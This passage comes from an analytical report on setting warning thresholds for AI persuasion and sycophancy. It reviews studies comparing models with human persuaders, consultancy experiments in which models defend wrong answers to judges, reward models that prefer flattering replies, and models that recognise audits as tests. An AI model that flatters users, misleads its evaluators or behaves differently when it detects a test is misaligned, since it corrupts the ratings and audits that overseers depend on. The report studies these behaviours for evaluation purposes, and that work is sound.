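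With 100 topics, Gemini's rise is roughly ten times its standard error. An average over the six models in the table would have fallen from one generation to the next, hiding a severe deterioration at one company. So an alarm has to track each company's models separately.

Whether Gemini 3 Pro attempted to persuade more or less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on how long it was set to reason. It made the attempt in about 90% of cases when set to reason briefly and in about 25% when set to reason at length, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who tested only the longer setting might have reported an improvement. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings.

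The choice of judge matters less, but it can still trigger a false alarm. When Kowal and colleagues gave the same GPT-4o conversations to five different judging models, the attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%. A developer who switched judges between releases could see a nine-point change in a model that had not changed. Rates also varied widely among successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no overall trend. Calculations based only on the number of answers leave out this variation, and a larger test of each version does not reduce it.

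Google's own testing of Gemini 3 Pro shows the opposite danger, a missed alarm. Google found the model more inclined to manipulate than its predecessors but saw no evidence that it was more effective. Yet the odds that a conversation changed someone's belief had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The uncertainty was so large that even a doubling was not statistically significant, so the lack of a significant result gives little reassurance. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the model had become more persuasive.

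FAR.AI's test measures whether a model obeys harmful requests, but a model could refuse them all and still learn during training to make its mistakes convincing.

### Sycophancy scores in system cards

Companies also report sycophancy scores in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. According to the fact-checking note *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. Scores changed less after that. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) describes Opus 4.7's results as close to those of earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and noticeably better than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself.

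Although the sycophancy score stayed flat, Anthropic's expert testers found Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", meaning it gave way when a user objected. The score comes from Petri 2.0, an automated audit tool that rates models from 1 to 10 on a mixture of how often a behaviour occurs and how bad it is. A model that flattered people more often but more mildly could therefore keep the same score.

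A score may also fall because the model has become better at recognising tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collects Anthropic's figures for how often a model internally treats an audit as a test and lets that shape a substantive choice. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. Without one, nobody can tell how much of an improvement in a sycophancy score would carry over to ordinary use.

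Those four figures also look like an acceleration, since the last rise was seven points and the one before it was only one. Anthropic would need about 1,500 independent transcripts per model to tell that difference from chance. The sequence alternates between two product lines, Opus and Mythos, which may simply differ. The figure rose eight points between the two Mythos models, but there is no third Mythos figure to show whether the rise is accelerating.

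### Fast but harmless, flat but harmful

Even a perfectly measured change in the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve, is a poor guide to damage. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and evaluators approve all the right ones. If the false approval rate rises from 1% to 3%, it has tripled, but only about 2% of the approved answers are wrong. If the rate stays at 60% from one release to the next, 29% of the approved answers are wrong every time, and an alarm that responds only to change never goes off. A developer who starts measuring after its evaluators have already been misled will treat the existing rate as normal.

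The Institute's work on politics shows the same gap between trend and harm. Its persuasion experiments found that larger models were more persuasive. A separate experiment compared people who researched political issues using conversational AI with people who searched the internet. The two groups improved almost equally, believing more accurate information and less misinformation afterwards. The AI in that experiment was not told to persuade anyone, so the result does not rule out harm from more persuasive models, but it does mean that a rising persuasion score cannot be used to measure how many users are misinformed.

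A developer can partly fix this weakness by comparing each new model with a fixed older model as well as with its predecessor. A rise of three points per release would then exceed the 6.8-point limit by the third release, even though no single rise would. But the developer needs to choose an older model whose evaluators were judging reasonably well, which requires deciding what level is acceptable.

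Speed is most useful once such a level exists, because it helps the developer decide how far below that level to set the alert threshold. The estimate of speed will be rough, so a cautious developer would plan for the faster end of its range, and can do this without first proving that the trend is accelerating.

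## Whether outperforming human persuaders is the right line

Comparing a model with human persuaders gives evaluators a way to choose an alarm level without first measuring harm. Societies have long experience of people who persuade for a living, and many protections assume that persuaders have human limits. Courts let each side answer the other, and customers can often cancel a doorstep sale. Fraudsters who want to reach a thousand victims need enough staff to talk to them. Societies have used these protections to cope with persuaders similar to a model that is no better than a skilled person, but that experience doesn't show that the protections will work against a model that persuades better.

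A company can use what it knows about how people make and defend mistakes to decide how long evaluators should spend on an answer, or when a second person should look at it. That knowledge is a poor guide to a model that defends its mistakes more convincingly than people do.

However, some protections depend on there being few persuaders, and these could fail before a model outperforms human persuaders. A model that only matches a good salesperson can hold thousands of conversations at once, and a trick that wins approval during training can spread through all of its answers.

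### Models against paid and trained persuaders

The largest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in total. They registered the designs and main analyses in advance. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, and the human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters. All the human persuaders except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

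| Human persuaders | Number | How far they moved opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

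The points measure how far opinions moved on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to people who chatted about something non-political. The debaters chose the policy questions and had about eight hours of paid research time. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each earlier conversation had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual persuader moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, four points less than the AI average.

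In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants on American policy questions. In the first, talking to a model raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using Claude 3.5, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

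This comparison is weaker than it looks because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and could not respond to objections, whereas the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns. The result shows that a chat with AI works better than a campaign advert, but a person chatting in the same format might also have beaten the advert. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the human video blank, so the researchers adapted an estimate from the earlier study.

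In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to two-option questions. Persuaders, either people or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards an assigned answer that could be right or wrong. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person.

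Results elsewhere are less consistent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes some studies in which models matched or beat people and others in which they did worse, and attributes much of the variation to context. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues may also have favoured AI, because the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and the chat software stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. The evidence that AI has overtaken skilled people is therefore strong for text conversations between strangers, but much weaker for speech or for people who already know each other.

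### An alarm that never turns off

Where models already persuade better than people, a warning threshold set at the human level will flag every new model of similar ability. Even Grok 4, the least persuasive model on immigration in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, clearly beat the human video. The researchers left the human comparison out of their second experiment, partly because models had already surpassed it. Yet the models still differed. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the answers of about 17% of participants and Grok 4 those of about 11%, relative to people who talked to no chatbot. A threshold at the human level would have flagged both models without distinguishing between them.

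Outperforming human persuaders can be a useful warning sign only once. When a model first crossed that line, it was a good time to check whether existing protections against persuasion still worked. But a developer can't use later crossings to judge whether its next model is worse than its last one.

Outperforming human persuaders is also weak evidence of lasting harm. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. But even a brief effect on evaluators matters, because their ratings enter training straight away, whether or not they change their minds a month later.

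### Tracking the margin over people

A developer could instead record how far each model outperforms people and treat a growing margin as a warning sign. This lets the developer rank models again, but the human baseline doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose one model moves opinions by 12 points and its successor by 15, while debaters manage 8. The margin grows from 4 points to 7. Against ordinary people who manage 5, it grows from 7 to 10. The increase is three points either way, and the developer could have found it by comparing the two models directly.

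Reporting changes in the margin as percentages makes the choice of human opponents matter more than it should. The same three-point rise is a 75% increase in the margin over debaters but a 43% increase in the margin over ordinary people, so a company could make a change look smaller by choosing weaker opponents. The margin can also shrink because human persuaders have improved, for example by learning from AI, in which case the model may still mislead listeners as often as before.

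Human persuaders are a useful baseline when the test changes. A model may score higher on a new set of questions only because they are easier. Testing human persuaders on both sets shows how much easier the new one is.

### Holding information equal

AI's advantage in the British experiments seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI whose messages were limited to about 55 words and delayed by about 92 seconds. It tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

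The restricted AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims helped too. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether listeners felt that the persuader had made things up.

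If the warning sign were a model persuading better than people at equal length and speed, it would not have appeared yet, so its appearance could mark something new. But a model can fit more claims into the same length. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five claims after coaching. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was only as persuasive as they were. With the same number of claims, it might have been less persuasive.

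Researchers also disagree about whether information is the right thing to hold equal. Chen and colleagues found that telling models to persuade with information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 0.204 to 0.110. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers changed opinions no more than others did. Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's advantage to words of total certainty, such as "completely". But in the British experiments, the AI used fewer such words than people did and was still more persuasive. If the source of the advantage varies between models and settings, a developer that equalises one feature may miss the one that produces the advantage.

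A stronger objection for evaluators is that the volume of information may be what impairs their judgement. Suppose an evaluator has 30 minutes and needs two minutes to check a claim. They can check every claim in an answer with 12, but only 15 in an answer with 37. If they pick those 15 at random, they will miss a single false claim 59% of the time, even if no sentence in the longer answer is more persuasive than those in the shorter one. A test that cuts every answer to human length would not measure this danger, though it would still exist in the product.

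A developer could run both versions. If evaluators approve more wrong answers only when the answers are full length, the developer can give them more time or train the model to write less. If evaluators still approve more wrong answers when length and claims are equal, those remedies will not be enough.

### Counting only false conclusions

A developer who uses questions with known answers can count only persuasion towards wrong answers, which keeps most good arguments out of the score. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people were right 70% of the time on their own, 62% when a human persuader argued for the wrong answer, and 55% when Claude did.

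Claude's lead over human persuaders was also larger when it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude to the wrong answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. For right answers, the figures were 88.6% and 85.1%. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a significant lead over people only when the model argued for the wrong answer, although it reused the human results from the first experiment. A developer that looked only at overall persuasion in the follow-up would have seen no significant difference and missed that lead.

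These results also show how much more often quiz takers followed right advice than wrong advice. This gap does not penalise a model simply for being convincing, because it stays the same if the model becomes equally more persuasive with both kinds of advice. The gap was about 50 percentage points with human persuaders and about 43 with Claude. People were therefore less able to separate good advice from bad with Claude, which is close to what impaired judgement means.

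Both measures depend on how the test is set up. Claude led human persuaders by about 13 points on the first question, but its lead shrank by roughly one point with each further question. Its persuasiveness declined mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently resisted one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed Claude less often in general, but this did not happen with human persuaders. A short test would therefore make the same model look more dangerous than a long test would.

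Even counting only persuasion toward false conclusions, the alarm would always be on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was already better than paid people at misleading others, at least when those people were ordinary online workers and the task used general quiz questions.

### A human expert defending a wrong answer

Unlike voters and quiz takers, evaluators usually judge a long piece of work that they could not easily have produced themselves. So the fairest human to compare a model with is an expert who knows more than the evaluator and defends a wrong answer.

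Researchers who study debate between AI systems have used almost this set-up, called consultancy, since 2023. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and half the time it has to be the wrong one. The judge lacks the expert's knowledge but can ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model actively tries to mislead the person who rates it (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge.

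The questions in the 2023 experiment were about science fiction stories that only the consultant could read. The consultant could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 74% of the time with human consultants, many of them university debaters, and 84% of the time when two people argued for opposite answers. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived judges in 40% of cases, compared with 13% for GPT-4. The experiment included only 172 consultancy sessions in total, but AI at that time was clearly worse than human persuaders at deceiving judges.

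*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and more capable AI consultants. Human judges were right 78% of the time with a consultant, compared with 60% when they had no help and 88% when two models debated. The researchers also made consultants more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones, and the AI judges used in this part of the study became less accurate. RLHF also selects whatever wins approval, so the finding is a more direct warning about training than any result on voters. It does not establish that human judges would also have become less accurate.

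The newest consultancy result comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The study had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. The consultant was right half the time, and human judges went from 51% accuracy before the consultancy to 49% afterwards, no better than guessing. With debate, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

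The fall from 78% to 49% does not show a trend, because the judges in the 2024 experiment could rely on quotations that software had checked against the story, and the two sets of questions have little in common. Carro and colleagues also did not test human consultants, so their result cannot show whether Claude Opus 4.5 misleads judges more often than a human expert would.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI advisers with human ones. Participants answered science, logic and probability questions, then discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. They trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A record of good advice also increased trust in AI advisers more than in human ones. However, the human advisers were other participants, and a trained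 expert might have done better.

Another of their experiments tested whether people learn whom to distrust, which is one of the protections they rely on. After four questions, an AI adviser tried to talk each participant out of a correct answer they felt sure of. Participants who had been told the right answer after each question gave in 67% of the time if the adviser had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result is somewhat at odds with the behavior of the quiz takers who became warier of Claude, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Many evaluators never find out which of their approvals were mistakes, so a comparison with human experts has to give participants the same feedback that evaluators actually get.

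### Building the comparison for evaluators

Consultancy is an imperfect test of ordinary training because the consultant may have to defend an answer it would not endorse, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) says can make consultancy artificially weak. The distortion could go in either direction. A model told to mislead may do more damage than it would in normal use. But a model trained to be honest may argue badly for an answer it can tell is wrong, which Michael and colleagues suggest as one reason for GPT-4's poor performance. The same model might defend its own honest mistakes much more convincingly.

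Letting the consultant choose its answer is a partial remedy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and wrong answers still convinced the judges more often in consultancy than in debate.

A developer could go further and compare how well the model and human experts defend the same wrong answers. It would collect questions that the model got wrong, keep the model's explanations, and pay experts to write the best defence they can of the same answers. Evaluators would judge both sets of explanations with their usual time and tools. The developer would mix in correct answers so that evaluators could not succeed by rejecting everything. Because the experts and the model defend the same errors, a model that has stopped making crude mistakes would not look worse merely because its remaining mistakes are subtle.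 If evaluators approved wrong answers 50% of the time with the model's explanations and 40% of the time with the experts', the developer would need about 390 independent judgements of each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even this comparison should not set the danger level alone, because skilled people are already good at misleading evaluators. In 2023, dishonest human consultants deceived judges in 40% of cases, which is above the 37.5% danger level in the earlier example of a false approval rate. A developer with that limit would have to act on a model that deceived judges only as often as those consultants did.

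## How much flattery is normal among people, and whether that sets the bar

A sycophancy score means little on its own. If a model sides with its users 60% of the time, it may be flattering them, or 60% of them may be in the right. People also flatter each other, often out of kindness, and an adviser who never took anyone's side would be useless to someone who had done nothing wrong. Asking people the same questions gives a human baseline, which might separate ordinary support from excessive support.

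### Eleven models against human advice

In a study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues put three sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a version of GPT-4o that predates the flattering one OpenAI withdrew. The table shows how often the replies endorsed the user's actions.

| Questions | Number | Human endorsement rate | Average model endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
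| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Posts by people whom a Reddit forum judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceitful or illegal acts | 6,560 | Not measured | 47% |

The posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were at fault. The models had to answer these posts with one of the forum's two verdicts. For the other two sets, GPT-4o sorted each reply into one of four groups: open endorsement, open rejection, implied endorsement, or neutral. Two human annotators who tried the same task agreed on only 49% of replies, but on 84% when they only had to tell open endorsement from open rejection. The researchers therefore left out the other two groups, so the rates for these sets cover only replies that openly took a side.

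All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures describe a past generation. They may also understate the sycophancy that users of those models experienced, because it tends to get worse in longer conversations, according to the researcher Dana Calacci in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

### Percentages and percentage points

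The study's best-known result is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, this figure covers the advice questions and the forum posts together. It must be in percentage points, because the human rate on the forum posts is zero and nothing can be 49% more than zero. On the advice questions alone, people affirmed users 39% of the time and models averaged 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher and more than double. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at 58%.

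A developer who set an alarm at "50% above the human rate" would have to say whether it meant a relative difference or percentage points. The threshold would be about 59% in the first case and 89% in the second. The average model's rate falls between the two, so it would set off the alarm only if the difference were relative.

The size of the gap also depends on the replies the researchers left out. Cheng and colleagues published the counts for the advice questions in a preprint, so readers can calculate the rates for all replies.

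| | Openly endorsed the user | Openly rejected what the user did | Took no clear side |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

On this count, the gap in endorsement shrinks from 48 points to 13, although models still endorse users about twice as often as people do. One small model, Mistral-7B, falls slightly below the human rate, and Qwen roughly matches it. Models and people differ more in how often they criticize. People openly faulted the user in about one reply in five, compared with about one in thirty for the models. A developer who tracked only praise would miss most of that difference.

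### What flattery does to the person who reads it

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed or faulted them. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

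| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply presented as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

These are relative differences between people who got the flattering reply and those who got the critical one. In the live chat, 25% is about one point on a seven-point scale. Flattery also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict (50% did, compared with 75% after a critical reply). In the first and third experiments, participants trusted the flattering model 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

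The experiments had no neutral condition, so the critical replies may have caused some of the difference by making people more apologetic. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident.

Participants rated the flattering and critical models as equally objective, according to Stanford, which suggests that many did not notice the flattery, rather than noticing and enjoying it. If so, they rated the flattering replies' quality higher partly because their judgement was impaired, as in evaluator manipulation. But they were judging advice about themselves, whereas annotators often judge replies to someone else.

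### A human rate of zero

The human rate on the forum posts is 0% because the researchers treated the most upvoted comment as the forum's verdict and kept only posts where that comment blamed the writer. If one in five commenters on these posts would have sided with the writer, a commenter picked at random would endorse 20% of the writers. If the researchers had instead picked posts where the top comment backed the writer, the human rate would have been 100% and no model could have looked sycophantic. The 51% is how often models disagree with the top comment, and a model may disagree because it flatters or because it has different moral standards.

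*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of sycophancy tests run on the same 11 models, includes a way to tell these explanations apart. It used 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had backed the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view. A model with consistent standards should side with the same party both times. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts, with rates ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B.

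This test works better as a warning sign because it does not depend on how harsh the forum is. But a model that thought neither party was to blame would also clear both parties, since it had only two verdicts to choose from. The researchers also assume that a person would side with only one party, but they did not test people who, like the model, had heard only one version of the story.

Siding with whoever is speaking is particularly worrying in a model that people evaluate. If two evaluators hold opposite views and the model agrees with each, both will approve. Adding more evaluators would not expose the problem, because each would see an answer that matched their own view.

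### Counting other kinds of flattery

ELEPHANT also counts less obvious ways of protecting a user's self-image. On the advice questions, models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, versus 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, versus 60%. These results don't independently confirm the *Science* study, because the two papers share most of their authors and many of their questions.

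The researchers had no human replies to another 3,777 statements, each based on a doubtful assumption, so they used 50% as the baseline. The models accepted the assumption 86% of the time, which is 36 points above that baseline, or 86 points too often if the right rate is zero. Cheng, Yu and colleagues leave readers to decide which baseline to use.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compared 7,657 messages from five models with 372 top Reddit comments on the same topics. The models were answering simulated users in everyday conversations and had not been told to persuade anyone. At least one persuasive technique appeared in 99.96% of the models' messages and 63.4% of the comments.

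That gap is weak evidence about flattery. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' messages and 22.6% of the comments. Giving reasons is often just good advice, and longer replies have room for more techniques. People made more appeals to negative emotions, and only people used threats. Models and people gave compliments at similar rates, so an alarm based on compliments would not have flagged these models, while one based on endorsing users' actions would have flagged all 11 models in the *Science* study.

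### Strangers, friends and professionals

Nearly all the human advice in the *Science* study came from Reddit, mostly from the most upvoted comments. Commenters have little to lose by hurting a stranger's feelings, and their votes come from onlookers, who may enjoy bluntness. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University similarly argued in a letter to *Science* that highly rated comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they are also likely to flatter (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

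Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play, and that no baseline is perfect. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral source. Their findings also held with the judgements of paid online workers instead. They leave open whether people closer to the user would differ from the models more or less.

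Friends seem likely to be gentler than anonymous commenters because they have a relationship to protect. But they may also know the other person in the conflict and have to live with the results of their advice. Cheng, Yu and colleagues argue that this accountability limits how much friends flatter, though neither study measured it.

A model in training is more like an employee whose manager is about to review them than like a friend or a commenter. Such an employee might flatter as much as a model does, which would help explain the models' behaviour. But no company would want its quality checks to depend on a nervous employee being honest.

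For personal advice, a professional is probably a better standard than a friend or a commenter. A good counsellor can take someone's distress seriously without approving of what they did, and has professional duties to meet. The *Science* study can't show how often professionals endorse the people they advise, because only 39 of its 3,027 human answers came from advice columnists. If columnists took a side as often as the other people did, about 12 of their answers would count towards the rate, giving it a standard error of about 14 points. A developer would need professionals to answer about 1,300 questions to reduce that error to 2.4 points.

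### What evaluators reward

A developer could also ask how much flattery evaluators reward. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024, first published in 2023), analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic, using 23 features such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user. Agreement was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though they also rewarded truthfulness. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify even a small bias.

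Cheng, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer collections of ratings. Across 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive replies that agreed with each one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a bare correction such as "that doesn't seem right to me" is a poor answer even when it is true. The reward model usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

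The researchers then told a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception. When the reward model picked the best reply, about 75% of its choices on the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. A selector that always preferred the truth reduced this to about 25%, so in many cases the reward model chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

People did better than chance but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These evaluators had no internet access and were judging replies to someone else's mistake, so the false replies did not flatter them personally. When they chose one, it was most likely because it had convinced them. This is closer to evaluator manipulation than the *Science* study, where people rated advice about themselves. However, the researchers had selected the most convincing false replies, so the experiment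 shows that evaluators can be misled, not how often this happens in ordinary training.

The amount of flattery evaluators reward cannot set the acceptable level, because those rewards produce the flattery. A developer can still use what evaluators reward as an early indicator. Evaluators who compare a true reply with an equally well-written false one should nearly always choose the true one. If they choose the false one more often with each new model, training on their ratings will make the problem worse.

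### Human levels of flattery for a billion users

More than a billion people now use AI, so even a model that flattered no more than people do could cause a lot of harm. In the *Science* experiments, flattery distorted people's judgement just as much whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. Reducing a model's flattery to the human rate would make flattering replies less common, but each one would do as much damage as before.

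People are also less likely to hear any disagreement when the same rate of flattery comes from a single source. Suppose someone is in the wrong and asks three friends, each of whom has a 39% chance of backing them, independently of the others. The chance that all three back them is about 6%. If they instead ask one model with the same 39% rate three times, and it gives the same verdict each time, the chance of hearing no disagreement stays at 39%. The difference would be smaller in practice because real friends influence each other, but a widely used model still removes some of the variety of opinion that lets people discover they are wrong.

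Reducing flattery too far also has drawbacks. Meng warned that less sycophantic models might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues told models to validate users less, the models stopped validating them even where it was appropriate, and scored below people. A human baseline can show when a correction has gone too far.

A model can also reach the human level on one measure while still flattering people in other ways. Cheng, Yu and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B to validate users only where people had done so. On advice questions, its validation rate fell from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it. But it accepted the user's framing 27 points more often than people did, down from 30 before the retraining.

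A developer can reasonably treat a flattery score well above the human rate as a reason to investigate, provided the developer specifies which people and which behaviour are being counted. A score at or below that rate is weak evidence that a model is safe. When a question has a known answer, the human rate is irrelevant, and the developer should check whether the model abandons a correct answer to please someone. Sharma and colleagues tested this in 2023 by expressing doubt about models' correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

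## Whether several measures must agree

A developer that tracks many indicators will sometimes get an alarm by chance. Suppose it tracks ten, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on any harmless model. The chance of no alarm is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% of harmless models will set off at least one. If the developer acts only when two or more indicators agree, it will act on about 8.6% of harmless models. If it waits for three, it will act on about 1.2%.

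Agreement between measures also helps rule out innocent explanations. A persuasion score can rise because a model gives better arguments, and a false approval rate can rise because the model has stopped making crude errors. Neither explanation would account for a rise in both.

Requiring several indicators to agree also makes a developer more likely to miss manipulation, which may show up in only one of them. Suppose it affects one of the ten and gives that indicator an 80% chance of raising an alarm. A developer that waits for two alarms will act only 31% of the time, and only because another indicator gave a false alarm.

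### When indicators share their mistakes

Indicators that use the same prompts, raters or AI judge (a model that scores other models' outputs) tend to be wrong together. If two indicators each give a false alarm on 5% of harmless models, and their false alarms are independent, 0.25% of harmless models will trigger both. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.6, 3.1% will trigger both (0.05² + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95), about 12 times as many.

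The evidence from correlated indicators can be expressed as an equivalent number of independent ones. If *k* readings each have error variance *s*² and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is *s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The average of *n* independent readings has variance *s*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives *n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Five indicators with *r* = 0.6 therefore count as about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because *n* can't exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.7.

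In this formula, *r* is the correlation between errors, not between scores. Two good tests of the same behaviour should give similar scores because both respond to real differences between models. To estimate how often the tests are wrong together, a developer needs cases where it already knows the right result.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

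More accurate judges still make many of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. Adding five weaker, freely downloadable models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, but the three leading models alone were still slightly more accurate than the enlarged panel.

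A developer that uses one AI judge to score flattery, manipulative tactics and honesty may therefore have little more than one indicator. Sycophancy tests are particularly vulnerable to this problem because most rely on an automated judge that nobody has checked against people's perceptions of sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) addresses this concern.

### Do sycophancy tests rank models alike?

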